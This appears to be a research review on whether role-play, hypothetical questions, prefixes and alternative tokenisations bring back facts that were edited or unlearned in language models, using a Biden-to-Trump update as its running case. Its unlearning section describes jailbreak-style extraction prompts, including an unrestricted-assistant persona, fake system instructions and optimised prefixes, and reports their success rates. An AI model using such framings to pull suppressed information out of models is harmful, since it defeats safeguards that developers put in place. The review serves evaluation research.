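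PRISM is more likely to make the teacher say "Trump", because it trains the bare prompt to return the new answer. Biden's press secretary is a harder case because the character only implies the date, and she will name Trump if the model doesn't pick up on that cue. On real updates, PRISM's historical accuracy fell from 60.8% to 51.1% when Huang and colleagues reworded the dated question, and a date the model has to infer from a job title may have even less effect. Park and colleagues also relied on an explicit date, such as "In 2009", when they changed a model's answers through its temporal heads.

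Strengthening the old answer could also make it easier to bring back by other means. Ma and colleagues found that after ordinary edits, a model can revert to the old answer when a user doubts the new one. No one has measured whether PRISM makes this more likely.

Huang and colleagues suggest extending their approach to contexts other than time. An experimenter could add a loss for the press secretary's answer, but should first train the edit on dates alone and test it on characters from before and after the change. If the earlier characters named Biden and the later ones named Trump, the model would be inferring the date from the role. Training on the characters directly could produce the same answers without that inference.

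## Do role-play and hypothetical questions bring the old fact back?

No published study appears to have tested role-play or hypothetical questions on a model with edited weights. Researchers have tried both on models trained to forget something, and other kinds of prompt on edited models. The results make it likely that such questions would bring back some old answers, but they give no reliable estimate of how often.

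### Role-play and hypotheticals after unlearning

Unlearning trains a model to stop giving certain information, ideally so that it behaves as if it had never seen that information. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They finetuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 4,000 answers, then made it unlearn the 40 about two of the authors.

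The study compared four methods that change the model's weights. NPO makes the forgotten answers less probable than they are in a reference model, and SimNPO does the same with a simpler objective. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. RMU redirects the internal activations that the forgotten material produces. The standard measure compares the resulting model with one never trained on the two authors, and a perfect match scores 1. SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO each scored 0.919, and RMU scored 0.765.

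Gupta and colleagues then had a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write prompts in eight styles and reword the ones that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how much of the forgotten answer it contained, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Style of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
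| Direct question | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 80.0 |
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 | 80.0 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 85.6 |
| Fake system instruction | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Text to complete | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 | 66.9 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 | 53.1 |

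The model averaged 87.5% before unlearning, so most of the information was still accessible. But role-play and hypothetical prompts did no better than direct questions. Each style has 40 questions, so one question is worth 2.5 percentage points. For every method, the role-play and hypothetical scores are within two questions of the direct score.

However, the attacking model also wrote and reworded the direct questions, and the paper's one published example is an insistent request for the tested model to use its training data and answer in full. Gupta and colleagues give no leakage rate for plain English questions. Their results suggest that a role or a supposition adds little leakage when the question is already insistent, but they don't show how much it adds when the question is an ordinary one.

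They did try plain questions in seven other languages, and only 2.95% of the replies leaked. That figure can't fill the gap, because it uses a different measure (word overlap with a reference answer) and has no matching figure for the model before unlearning. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned about the authors in English may never have been able to answer in Hindi or Arabic.

Retrying also raises the success rates. If each attempt at a question succeeded 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). An ordinary user who sets up a role-play once would succeed at closer to the single-attempt rate.

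Some of the recovered facts may be guesses. The paper's main example is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and its published role-play example is that he is male. A model that had not been trained on this author could infer both from his name. Running the same attacks on a model trained without the two authors would show how many answers can be guessed. But guessing is unlikely to explain every success, because an easily guessed answer should leak under every method, and the leakage scores for the same questions were only weakly correlated between methods (from −0.02 to 0.29).

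The judge also makes mistakes. One researcher checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In one case, the judge gave a score of 0.739 to a reply in which the model had invented professions for an author's parents. In the published hypothetical example, the judge scored a correct answer at 0.190, just too low to count.

Finally, these prompts test only whether a model will drop its reluctance to answer. In the published role-play example, the model plays an AI assistant without restrictions. The hypothetical example uses the same persona, then asks the model to suppose that information is freely available. Neither example has a character who holds an outdated belief, as Biden's press secretary does in the earlier-date case, or a premise that changes the fact in question.

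### Would an edited model respond in the same way?

Some methods can both edit and unlearn facts. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat unlearning as an edit whose new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know", instead of a different fact, such as "Trump". They used AlphaEdit to make Llama2-7B refuse 40 questions about real-world facts. The model's replies contained 82% of the words in the correct answers before the edit and 8% afterwards. On questions it was supposed to keep answering, the figure was still 69% after the edit.

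Unlearning and editing leave the model in different states, though. After unlearning, the model refuses, replies vaguely or invents an answer where it used to give the fact. A persona without restrictions discourages refusal, and the old answer may then be the most probable one left. An edited model gives a new answer instead of refusing. If it plays an assistant with full access to information and someone asks who the president is, the new answer, "Trump", fits the role. For the old answer, "Biden", to appear, the framing has to weaken the new answer as well as make the old one available.

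This suggests that Gupta and colleagues' role-play prompts would work less well on edited models, but one of their own results points the other way. AltPO is the closest of the four methods to editing, since it teaches the model to give other answers in place of the forgotten ones. If a competing answer protected against role-play, AltPO should have leaked less than NPO and SimNPO. Under role-play it leaked about as much (77.5%, against 75.0% for NPO and 80.0% for SimNPO), and under hypotheticals it leaked the most of the three. Still, AltPO's several plausible alternatives may compete less strongly than a single answer that an edit has made nearly certain.

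An experimenter could use AlphaEdit to edit the same facts in two copies of a model, towards a refusal in one and a new answer in the other, and then give both copies the same role-play prompts. If the refusing copy gave the old answers more often, the gap would show how much a competing answer helps to suppress them.

Playing a character with an outdated belief could also cause the opposite error, where the model gives the new fact although the character would only know the old one. In Zhang's experiments on unedited models, most models could state correctly what a character had seen and heard, but still let the character use facts that were hidden from them. The models made nearly as many errors when asked to write the character's line as the author of the scene, so the instruction to play a role was not the main cause. An edited model playing the press secretary in 2022 might likewise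 state correctly that she has never heard of Trump's second term and still name Trump. The test could then miss an old fact that survives in the weights. The only fix that worked reliably in Zhang's experiments was to give the model only what the character could observe, which isn't possible when the fact is in the weights.

### Three kinds of hypothetical

The premise of a hypothetical question about an edited fact can be that the new fact is false, that the old fact is true, or that the change never happened. The correct answer depends on the premise, and so does what we can infer when a model gives the old answer.

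| Premise | Sample question | Is the old answer in the prompt? | Correct answer after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact is false | "Suppose Donald Trump were not president today. Who would be?" | No | Open: the premise doesn't say why he isn't president |
| The old fact is true | "Suppose Joe Biden were president today. Who would be president?" | Yes | Biden, because the premise says so |
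| The change never happened | "Suppose the last change of president had not taken place. Who would be president?" | No | Biden, but the model has to supply the name |

A premise that only denies the new fact leaves many possibilities open. If Trump had left office early, his vice-president, J. D. Vance, would have succeeded him. If Trump had lost the 2024 election, Kamala Harris would have won it. Biden would be president in neither case, so a model that names him has probably reverted to the old answer. This would count as leakage under the earlier definition, since nothing in the premise makes Biden correct.

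The same question is less useful after a correction. Because Sydney is Australia's largest city, any model might answer "Sydney" to "Suppose Canberra were not the capital of Australia. Which city would be?" The experimenter would have to compare the edited model with one that never had the error. The question is useless after a counterfactual edit, such as one that makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. If the prompt supposes that Dawkins did not write the book, "Stephen King" is a sensible answer, because the premise rules out Dawkins.

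A prompt that supposes the old fact is true makes the old answer correct but also supplies it, so the model could just copy it. Such a prompt is informative only if it asks about something else that depends on the old fact, such as who would be vice-president if Biden were president. The answer "Harris" would show that the model can still connect Biden's presidency with other facts, but not that the edited link itself has survived.

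Asking the model to imagine that the change never happened is the best of the three tests for updates. The prompt contains neither the old name nor the new one, and answering it requires information about both the change and what came before it. An old answer is historical recall, while a new answer suggests that the edit has displaced the old fact or that the premise didn't affect the answer. Asking the unedited model the same question would help separate these two explanations. The test doesn't apply to corrections, because nothing in the world changed. Australia didn't move its capital from Sydney to Canberra, so asking what the capital would be without that move falsely assumes that it happened.

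The hypothetical prompts in Gupta and colleagues' study don't clearly fit any of these three premises. Judging by the published example, the prompts change what information is supposed to be available but don't change the fact itself, so we can't use the 81.3% success rate to predict how edited models would handle any of the three.

### When the prompt contains the old answer

The nearest measurements for prompts that name the old answer come from edited models. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one after a certain kind of prefix. They tried three prefixes:

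- a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, up to three sentences long
- the old answer repeated several times
- a yes-or-no question that states the old fact, such as whether Joe Biden is the president of the US

They used two measures. OM is the percentage of prompts for which the model outputs the old answer. OP is the percentage for which the old answer is more probable than the new one. OP can be higher because a model may rank the old answer above the new one and still output something else. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with edits from CounterFact, the results were:

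| Method | Wikipedia summary (OM / OP) | Repetition (OM / OP) | Question (OM / OP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 / 58.2 | 61.7 / 64.0 | 38.4 / 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 / 55.0 | 40.2 / 42.4 | 37.2 / 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 / 73.6 | 68.2 / 72.0 | 34.5 / 35.7 |
| MEND | 35.2 / 39.6 | 34.5 / 38.4 | 33.7 / 38.4 |
| Finetuning | 49.5 / 51.7 | 30.7 / 36.0 | 29.1 / 31.4 |

These rates don't apply to edited facts in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts in the test set that had already brought back the old answer in a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. If a prefix worked on one fact in ten, a 55% rate in this set would amount to only 5% or 6% of all facts. The table is more useful for comparing prefixes and methods. For example, AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the prompts, but its edits still reverted more often than those of ROME and MEMIT under two of the three prefixes.

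All three prefixes contain the old answer, so the model may just be repeating it. Xie and colleagues didn't run a control with a prefix that names a different wrong answer, which would show how much repetition contributes. If an edited model answered "Biden" 60% of the time after a prefix that repeats Biden's name, and "Harris" 45% of the time after a prefix that repeats hers, only the 15-point difference would be evidence that the old fact survived. The same control works for hypotheticals that assume the old fact is true, and it requires one extra prompt per fact.

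Xie and colleagues tested which internal states bring the old answer back. They ran an edited model on a plain prompt and on the same prompt with a prefix, then copied one internal state at a time from the prefixed run into the plain run. Copying the state at the last token of the subject, in the early layers, made the new answer less probable, but the old answer did not overtake it. Copying the state at the last token of the prompt, in the later layers, made the old answer more probable than the new one. The prefix thus seems to weaken the edit first, and attention in the later layers then brings back the old answer.

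A few attention heads contribute a large part of the second step. When Xie and colleagues switched off the heads that most favoured the old answer in the model edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6% and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. They conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. But attention heads copy information between tokens, and the old answer appears in the prefix, so heads that merely copied it from there would give much the same result.

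Their experiment on unlearning is better protected against this objection because no prefix supplied the answer. They made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 50 targets from RWKU, a 2024 benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge, then searched automatically for prompt endings that brought the answers back. Again, a few attention heads in the later layers favoured the old answer. Removing the 10% of directions in their output that most favoured it cut its probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. However, the search tuned each ending to produce a particular answer, so the ending may have contained clues to that answer. The experiment is also small, with 50 prompts about 26 targets.

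### Prompts that leave the old answer out

Two experiments avoid the echo problem, and both suggest that a framing could revive an old answer by accident. In the first, reported in *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) gave edited and unlearned models the same questions split into tokens in different ways. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads, and the same string can be split in many ways, although the software normally uses only one. Across five models and six editing and unlearning methods, 38.6% of the alternative splits brought back the old answer.

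Baser and colleagues attribute this to how closely the model's internal state matches the one produced by the usual division. If the two are very similar, the edit still takes effect. If they are very different, the model no longer recognises the fact. In between, the edit can fail while the model still retrieves the old answer. Including the troublesome divisions in later edits reduced the problem but changed more of the neighbouring facts.

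A user of a chat service can't normally choose how the software divides the text, so role-play wouldn't do this directly. But a role-play preamble also changes the model's internal state at the subject, and could shift it into the same middle range. The extra words would then bring back the old answer, whatever role they described. A test therefore needs the neutral preamble discussed earlier.

The second experiment shows that text in front of a question can bring the old fact back. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, searched for a single prefix that would make an edited model return to its old answers. They optimized it on 1,000 facts from CounterFact and tested it on 1,000 others, using GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 with five editing methods. Since all the facts share one prefix, the prefix can't contain the answer to each.

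In one version, the prefix consists of 16 vectors that the experimenters feed directly into the model. With this prefix, the edited models' top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80.07% of the test facts. In the other version, the prefix is ordinary text that anyone could type, and the predictions matched for 49.0% of the facts on average and 46.2% for Llama 3. Some of the matches will be wrong answers that the prefix brought back, because the unedited model's prediction was not always right.

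The vectors work partly by changing the subject's key k, which weakens the edit's contribution ΔWk. For models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the size of ΔWk by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. But the reduction was about as large for facts that did not come back as for facts that did. Weakening the edit is evidently not enough to bring a fact back, and the model must also be able to retrieve the old answer.

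The prefixes also helped unedited models, raising the average share of factual questions they answered correctly from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. So part of the effect is a general improvement in recall, which a persona such as a historian or an expert might also produce. Testing the same persona on the unedited model would show whether it does.

Baser and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that old answers survive in edited weights and that wording alone can retrieve them. Their 49.0% figure is not a forecast for role-play, because an automatic search chose that text from a vast number of possibilities solely to retrieve the old answers. Someone who writes "You are Joe Biden's press secretary" is not trying to weaken the edit.

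### Rebuilding the old fact from connected facts

A role or a hypothetical can also lead a model back to the old answer when the edit has removed the direct link to it. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) studied an edit that moves Harry Potter from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school in the same fictional world. The edited model may still link Harry to Gryffindor and Gryffindor to Hogwarts. A question that begins "You are a Gryffindor prefect" would draw on both facts without mentioning Hogwarts.

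Baser and colleagues collected 1,406 chains of this kind, from one to five steps long. They ask about each step in turn, and record how often the model gives the original answer before and after the edit. For a chain i with nᵢ steps, let Rᵢ be the product of these frequencies before the edit and Rᵢ′ the product afterwards. Their score, Indirect Fact Recovery, is a weighted average of how much of each chain survives:

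IFR = Σ (Rᵢ′ / Rᵢ) / √nᵢ ÷ Σ 1 / √nᵢ

Short chains count for more because they point to the old fact more directly. Suppose that a model always gave the original answers before an edit. After the edit, it gives the old answer to the direct question 20% of the time and to a two-step chain 80% of the time. The score is (0.2 + 0.8/√2) / (1 + 1/√2), or about 0.45. A score of 1 would mean that the edit had changed neither rate.

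After AlphaEdit made the Hogwarts edit in Llama 3, the model got a perfect score on the usual efficacy test, but 80 of the 100 chains from Harry Potter to Hogwarts were still active.

| Length of chain | IFR | Chains still active |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.20 | 1 of 1 |
| Two steps | 0.81 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Three steps | 0.74 | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Four steps | 0.48 | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| Five steps | 0.40 | 12 of 14 (86%) |

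The paper gives an overall score of 0.780, but weighting these rows by the formula gives about 0.63, so the exact figure is doubtful. The rows show more clearly that the edit greatly reduced the old answer to the direct question but left most of the two-step routes intact.

Across the whole benchmark, methods that broke more chains also preserved fewer of the surrounding facts. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit had an IFR of 0.509 and preserved 89.0% of those facts, while ROME had an IFR of 0.134 and preserved only 68.5%. This trade-off is partly built into the score, because the links in a chain are often facts that an edit should leave alone. For example, Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts, and a method that changed only Harry's school would score badly for keeping that fact.

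A surviving chain of facts that leads to the old one is therefore more serious when the edit was meant to delete a fact than when it was meant to update one. After an update, the connected facts are mostly true history. A model should still be able to conclude from Biden's 2020 election win that he was president in 2022, and it needs such links to answer a hypothetical in which the last change of president never happened. After a deletion, the same links could reveal what the edit was meant to remove.

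A high IFR also doesn't show that the model would combine the connected facts to reach the old answer. It could say that Gryffindor is at Hogwarts and that Harry is in Gryffindor, and still answer "Ilvermorny" when asked about his school. ThinkEval scores the connected facts but not that final answer. In the dialogues of Ma and colleagues, edited models reverted after questions on related topics, which comes closer to showing that models sometimes draw the conclusion. A role-play test could check for this by asking the character about the connected facts first and the edited fact last, then comparing the result with a conversation that asks only the last question.

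## Does an answer given in character show what the model believes?

Suppose an edited model answers "Trump" to the bare prompt but "Biden" when it plays a character. It is tempting to conclude that the model still believes Biden is president and that the edit only changed its default answer. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The model retrieved "Biden" from its weights. It didn't copy the name from the prompt, guess it or give it by mistake.
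2. The character's answer reflects what the model itself treats as true, not what the model expects the character to say.
3. The model has one set of beliefs, which stays the same whichever character it plays.

Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as a working term for a combination of things they can measure: whether a model's activations represent a statement as true, whether the model stands by the statement when challenged, and whether it reasons from it. They don't claim that a model literally holds beliefs.

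### Did the old answer come from the weights?

Baser and colleagues used learned prefixes to show that edited weights can still produce old answers. They also used the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into word probabilities. In models edited with MEMIT, the old answer's probability normally fell in the later layers. With a prefix, it rose again at about the stage where the answer becomes likely in the unedited model. This fits the idea that the model retrieves the old fact much as it did before the edit, although the logit lens can't establish that the underlying computation is the same.

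Role-play can also cause wrong answers in models that haven't been edited. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, told four models to play 100 historical figures and asked them who was US president in a given year or who was, for example, the 41st president. The models made no mistakes out of character, but in character Llama-3.1-8B got only 92% of the questions it answered right. Accuracy fell by about eight percentage points for Gemma-2-9b and GPT-4.1-nano, and very little for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also fell when the models played living people. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in how the models represent time during role-play.

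A model that gets the date wrong by a few years may name the previous president, who is also the pre-edit answer if the edit was recent. An experimenter can estimate how often this happens by asking the same characters about offices that nobody edited. The error may be rarer in current models, since most of the models tested were small.

### Does the character speak for the model?

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model that plays a historical figure also comes to treat that figure's beliefs as true. They studied 15 personas, ten of them real people and five of them general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They sorted statements by present-day truth and by the persona's likely view, as in these examples for Charles Darwin:

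| | Darwin would endorse it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement. For a press secretary in 2022, "Joe Biden is the president" is like the aether statement because it is false today but true as far as she knows.

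The paper uses four ways of inducing a persona:

- a system prompt that describes the character, the period, the style of speech and the limits of the character's knowledge
- up to 32 questions and answers that give biographical facts in the first person, without naming the character
- persona finetuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on self-descriptions in character

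The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the smaller Qwen 3 8B was a comparison. Llama adopted the character's identity in every test with the system prompt and in 98.4% of tests after persona finetuning, but in only 50.4% of tests with 32 biographical facts.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements to see whether persona finetuning had changed the model's internal representation of truth. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one 1. After finetuning, falsehoods that the persona would endorse scored 0.43 on Llama, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the persona would endorse. Finetuning had raised the score for these falsehoods by only 0.05, so most of the 0.43 probably reflects how plausible the outdated theories sound.

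Every method gave the endorsed falsehoods some advantage over the rejected ones, mostly because all the statements' scores fell and those of the endorsed falsehoods fell least. With a system prompt, the endorsed falsehoods dropped by 0.91 and the rejected ones by 1.88, in raw probe units that aren't comparable with the 0-to-1 scale. Some of the advantage had little to do with the persona. On Llama, it was 0.88 with facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about other personas and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. On Qwen, neither the facts about other personas nor the neutral facts produced an advantage.

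Open Character Training changed the probe scores more than persona finetuning did. On the 0-to-1 scale, it raised the endorsed falsehoods relative to the rejected ones by 0.201 on Llama and 0.089 on Qwen. Persona finetuning had almost no such effect on Llama and a smaller one on Qwen (0.047). The character-trained Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The shift in Llama's probe scores is more certain than its size, because three measurements of it are all positive but range from 0.04 to 0.39. The 0.201 comes from a probe retrained on the new model, the 0.04 from the original probe, and the 0.39 from the original probe recalibrated without changing its direction.

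### Standing by the claim

Sturgeon and colleagues also made it appear that the model had endorsed a falsehood, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

| Response | Training | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood by the claim | Persona finetuning | 14.2% | 17.3% |
| | Open Character Training | 62.3% | 41.6% |
| Reasoned from the claim | Persona finetuning | 34.5% | 26.4% |
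| | Open Character Training | 70.1% | 53.8% |

Sturgeon and colleagues' summary includes an example in which a model finetuned to play Darwin says that the aether pervades all of space. When challenged, it replies that it is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The model gives up the claim but stays in character. The retreat could be part of the role, because the persona's description calls Darwin modest and ready to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't explain the overall result, since 64.9% of the time the persona-finetuned Llama models stood by true statements that the persona would endorse.

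The probe results and the models' responses to challenges agree to some extent. Persona-finetuned models stood by a statement about 7% of the time when its probe score was low (one standard deviation below the mean) and 27% of the time when it was high (one standard deviation above).

The paper also includes models with emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly well beyond that topic. In Llama, this training raised the probe scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, so the probes can detect change, and the small effect of persona finetuning isn't just a failure to detect it. However, these models also defended ordinary factual errors whose probe scores had hardly moved. A model that keeps defending a claim when challenged may therefore do so with claims in general, rather than because it believes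 that one.

### What a truth probe measures

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. They also trained the probes on plain text but tested them on statements in a chat format. On Llama, the probes still distinguished true from false statements well in layer 56, but did no better than chance in layers 24 to 30. The raw-unit figures for the system prompt and the biographical facts come from layer 30, so they are less reliable than the layer-56 results for Open Character Training.

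A probe reading taken during role-play can also change with the role. Lampinen and colleagues found that role-play conversations can reverse which answers a model represents as factual. When they had Gemma 3 play both sides of an argument about whether it is conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. It changed much less after a story that was clearly fiction. They conclude that the representation follows the current role and that the model's knowledge doesn't change.

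These reversals are far larger than the effects Sturgeon and colleagues found with system prompts. One likely reason is that Lampinen and colleagues replayed whole conversations in which the model appeared to have already made the claims, whereas a system prompt only describes a character. So even if a probe rated "Joe Biden is the president" as true during a long role-play, that rating might change when the role-play ended.

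Neither of these studies tested role-play on edited facts, where the results could differ. The model presumably never believed the aether theory, but before the edit it did answer that Biden was president. An experimenter could compare the probe scores of "Joe Biden is the president" and "Kamala Harris is the president" in the edited model, in and out of character. If the Biden statement scored higher even out of character, some of the old belief might have survived.

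### When the character knows too much

A model can also answer in character from its own knowledge instead of the character's. In one of Zhang's scenes, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character mentions the mirror and the warehouse, because the model understood the Spanish.

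When Zhang asked out of character whether the character could understand what was said, ten of the 11 open-weight models answered correctly for 87% to 100% of the scenes. Yet in the scenes they got right, their characters still used the hidden facts 68 points above the guessing baseline, about the same as across all scenes. One character claimed not to understand a word, then reported that the speech was about an envelope and a parking lot. Letting the models reason before replying made almost no difference for speech in an unknown language.

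Most proprietary models Zhang tested did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within about one point of the baseline in the main conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the prompt only listed the languages the character knew, but this fell to 3 points with more reasoning effort. Researchers therefore have to measure the rate of such lapses for each model, ideally with more than one prompt format.

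Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found the same lapse with facts stored in the weights, which are closer to edited facts. They asked six models, playing 40 characters, whether the character knew of something outside the character's time or world. They then asked a multiple-choice question about the same thing, with an option to decline. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit of the character's knowledge 86.9% of the time but declined to answer only 45.2% of the time. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash were 94.0% and 64.4%.

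Some of the correct answers could have been guesses. Han and colleagues checked for this by having the model play the person the question was about and asking it for a related fact. In five of the six models, 78% to 100% of the correct answers passed this check. The number of cases per model ranged from 60 for GPT-4o to 519 for GPT-5.5.

Such a lapse could make a press secretary in 2022 name Trump, but it could also produce the old answer, as when a character in 1930 names Biden. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, a model playing Marie Curie answered that she didn't know who the 46th US president was, then added that her husband had told her it was Joe Biden. This answer shows that the model could retrieve the name, but it isn't evidence of what Curie would have believed.

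An answer that doesn't fit the role may be even better evidence about the model than one that does. A model playing the press secretary should say "Biden" whatever it treats as true. A model playing a present-day schoolteacher has no reason to say it, so if it does, it must have favored the old answer over the new one without prompting from the role.

### Does the edit belong to the assistant or to the world?

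The remaining premise is that a model has one set of beliefs for all its characters. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether training can give a false belief to the model's own persona alone. The researchers finetuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents that described a mistake Qwen supposedly makes and gave the correct fact. In one set, Qwen wrongly believes that the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase works without lipoic acid. They then asked about the enzyme under five conditions: with a short and a long system prompt that called the model Qwen, one that called it Claude, one that told it to role-play Qwen, and no system prompt.

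With every prompt, the model reported that Qwen makes this mistake. But it made the mistake itself more often when the prompt called it Qwen, and most often when the prompt told it to role-play Qwen. In a sample answer given as Claude, the same model correctly answered that the enzyme needs lipoic acid.

The effect varied between mistakes. It was weaker for those that could harm the user, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only under industrial conditions, and it hardly appeared for one harmless mistake about haemoglobin. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the model described Qwen's mistake but didn't make it. The researchers had expected a stronger effect and regard the result as mostly negative. They also point out that the model may treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate Qwen. The high score for the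 role-play prompt fits that explanation.

An edit might attach to the assistant persona in a similar way. Suppose the assistant is the only speaker in the training data who says that Trump is president. The model could learn that this is what the assistant says, without learning that the president has changed. It would then pass the usual reliability test, because a chat model normally answers a bare question as the assistant. When asked to play a schoolteacher in Ohio, it might still answer "Biden". In that case, the model would be playing a role when it answered as the assistant, and its answer as the teacher would reflect what it believes.

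Another experiment with Qwen3-32B suggests that knowledge is less likely to attach to a persona when the training presents the new fact as an event in the world. The researchers taught the model facts from after October 2024, including Trump's election win, and also taught it that Qwen's knowledge ends in that month. If knowledge attached easily to personas, the model should often have declined to answer as Qwen. It declined 5% of the time with the short Qwen prompt, 17% when told to role-play Qwen, 2% as Claude and never without a system prompt. The researchers counted only refusals, so these figures don't show how many of the other answers were correct.

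An experimenter could test whether an edit has changed only the assistant persona by asking about the edited fact under the model's own name, under another assistant's name and with no system prompt. If the edit works only under the model's own name, it has probably changed the persona and not what the model believes about the world.

### Reading an old answer in character

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) criticises tests that only compare an edited model's output with the expected answer, because they measure what a model can be nudged to say, not whether its stored memory has changed. The same objection applies when a model gives the old answer in character, since the role also nudges what it says. If the prompt doesn't contain the old answer and guessing can't explain it, the answer shows that the information is still reachable, but not that the model believes it.

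Comparing several characters narrows down the explanation:

| Bare prompt | Press secretary in 2022 | Schoolteacher today | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Biden | Trump | The old fact is reachable, and the model gives it when the role calls for it |
| Trump | Trump | Trump | The model has lost the old fact, or has let the press secretary know too much |
| Trump | Biden | Biden | Role-play weakens the edit, or the edit applies only to the assistant |
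| Biden | Biden | Biden | The edit has failed |

When all three answers are "Trump", asking directly who was president in June 2022 can help separate the two explanations. If the model answers "Biden", it still has the old fact, and the error comes from the role-play.

When the model answers "Biden" while playing a teacher, it may not treat him as the current president, since it still names Trump outside the role. Stronger evidence would have to come from outside the role-play. The experimenter could end it, ask who would sign a bill that Congress passed this week, and then challenge the answer. Slocum and colleagues developed tests of this kind for implanted facts, and the same tests could show whether an old fact still guides the model's reasoning after an edit.

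## Does it matter which method made the edit?

Editing methods connect the new answer to the question in different ways, so the framings that break the connection can differ by method. Ma and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison, using false facts from CounterFact in Llama-2-7B-chat. They varied the text before the question, the form of the question and whether the user accepted the new fact, all of which a framing can also change. They didn't test prompts with characters, hypotheticals or dates.

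Each cell below shows the percentage of outputs that contained the new answer, then the percentage that contained the old one. The pronoun prompts follow a passage about the subject and refer to the subject as "it" or "he".

| Method | Direct prompt | Fill in the blank | After a related passage | The same, with a pronoun | User raises doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9 / – | 66.7 / 8.1 | 55.7 / 26.3 | 21.3 / 34.9 | 16.9 / 40.7 |
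| MEMIT | 99.9 / – | 73.4 / 5.5 | 81.2 / 14.5 | 39.6 / 27.3 | 24.2 / 33.9 |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0 / – | 61.6 / 15.6 | 90.6 / 11.4 | 85.7 / 12.2 | 7.1 / 42.7 |
| SERAC | 100.0 / – | 1.4 / 28.6 | 70.9 / 9.8 | 5.3 / 43.4 | 9.0 / 40.8 |
| In-context (IKE) | 99.7 / – | 97.8 / 16.8 | 93.2 / 8.2 | 83.5 / 8.7 | 1.3 / 49.3 |

The two numbers can add up to more than 100 because one output can contain both answers. On fill-in-the-blank prompts, this happened in at least 14.6% of IKE's outputs, so the second number overstates how often the model went back to the old answer.

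### ROME and MEMIT need the subject's name

ROME and MEMIT tie the new answer to the last token of the subject's name. A question such as "The language of it is" lacks that token, although the passage before it names the subject. Replacing the name with a pronoun cut MEMIT's accuracy from 81.2% to 39.6% and nearly doubled reversion. Finetuning lost only five points, possibly because it doesn't tie the new answer to one position in the prompt.

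Role-play questions often leave the subject out. Someone talking to a model that is playing Joe Biden's press secretary might ask "Who do you work for?" and never mention the United States. If an edited model gave the old answer, the cause could be the missing name rather than the role. An experimenter should use the subject's full name in every framing, or try the pronoun without a role as a control.

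Ma and colleagues found that 38% of MEMIT edits reverted in dialogues where GPT-4 played the user, but the last question could have supplied the old answer. They had told GPT-4 to finish by asking which of the two answers was right, as in "a basketball player or a baseball player". In a further 22% of dialogues, the model withdrew the new answer without returning to the old one. The dialogues covered only MEMIT, so it's unclear whether edits made with another method would have held up better.

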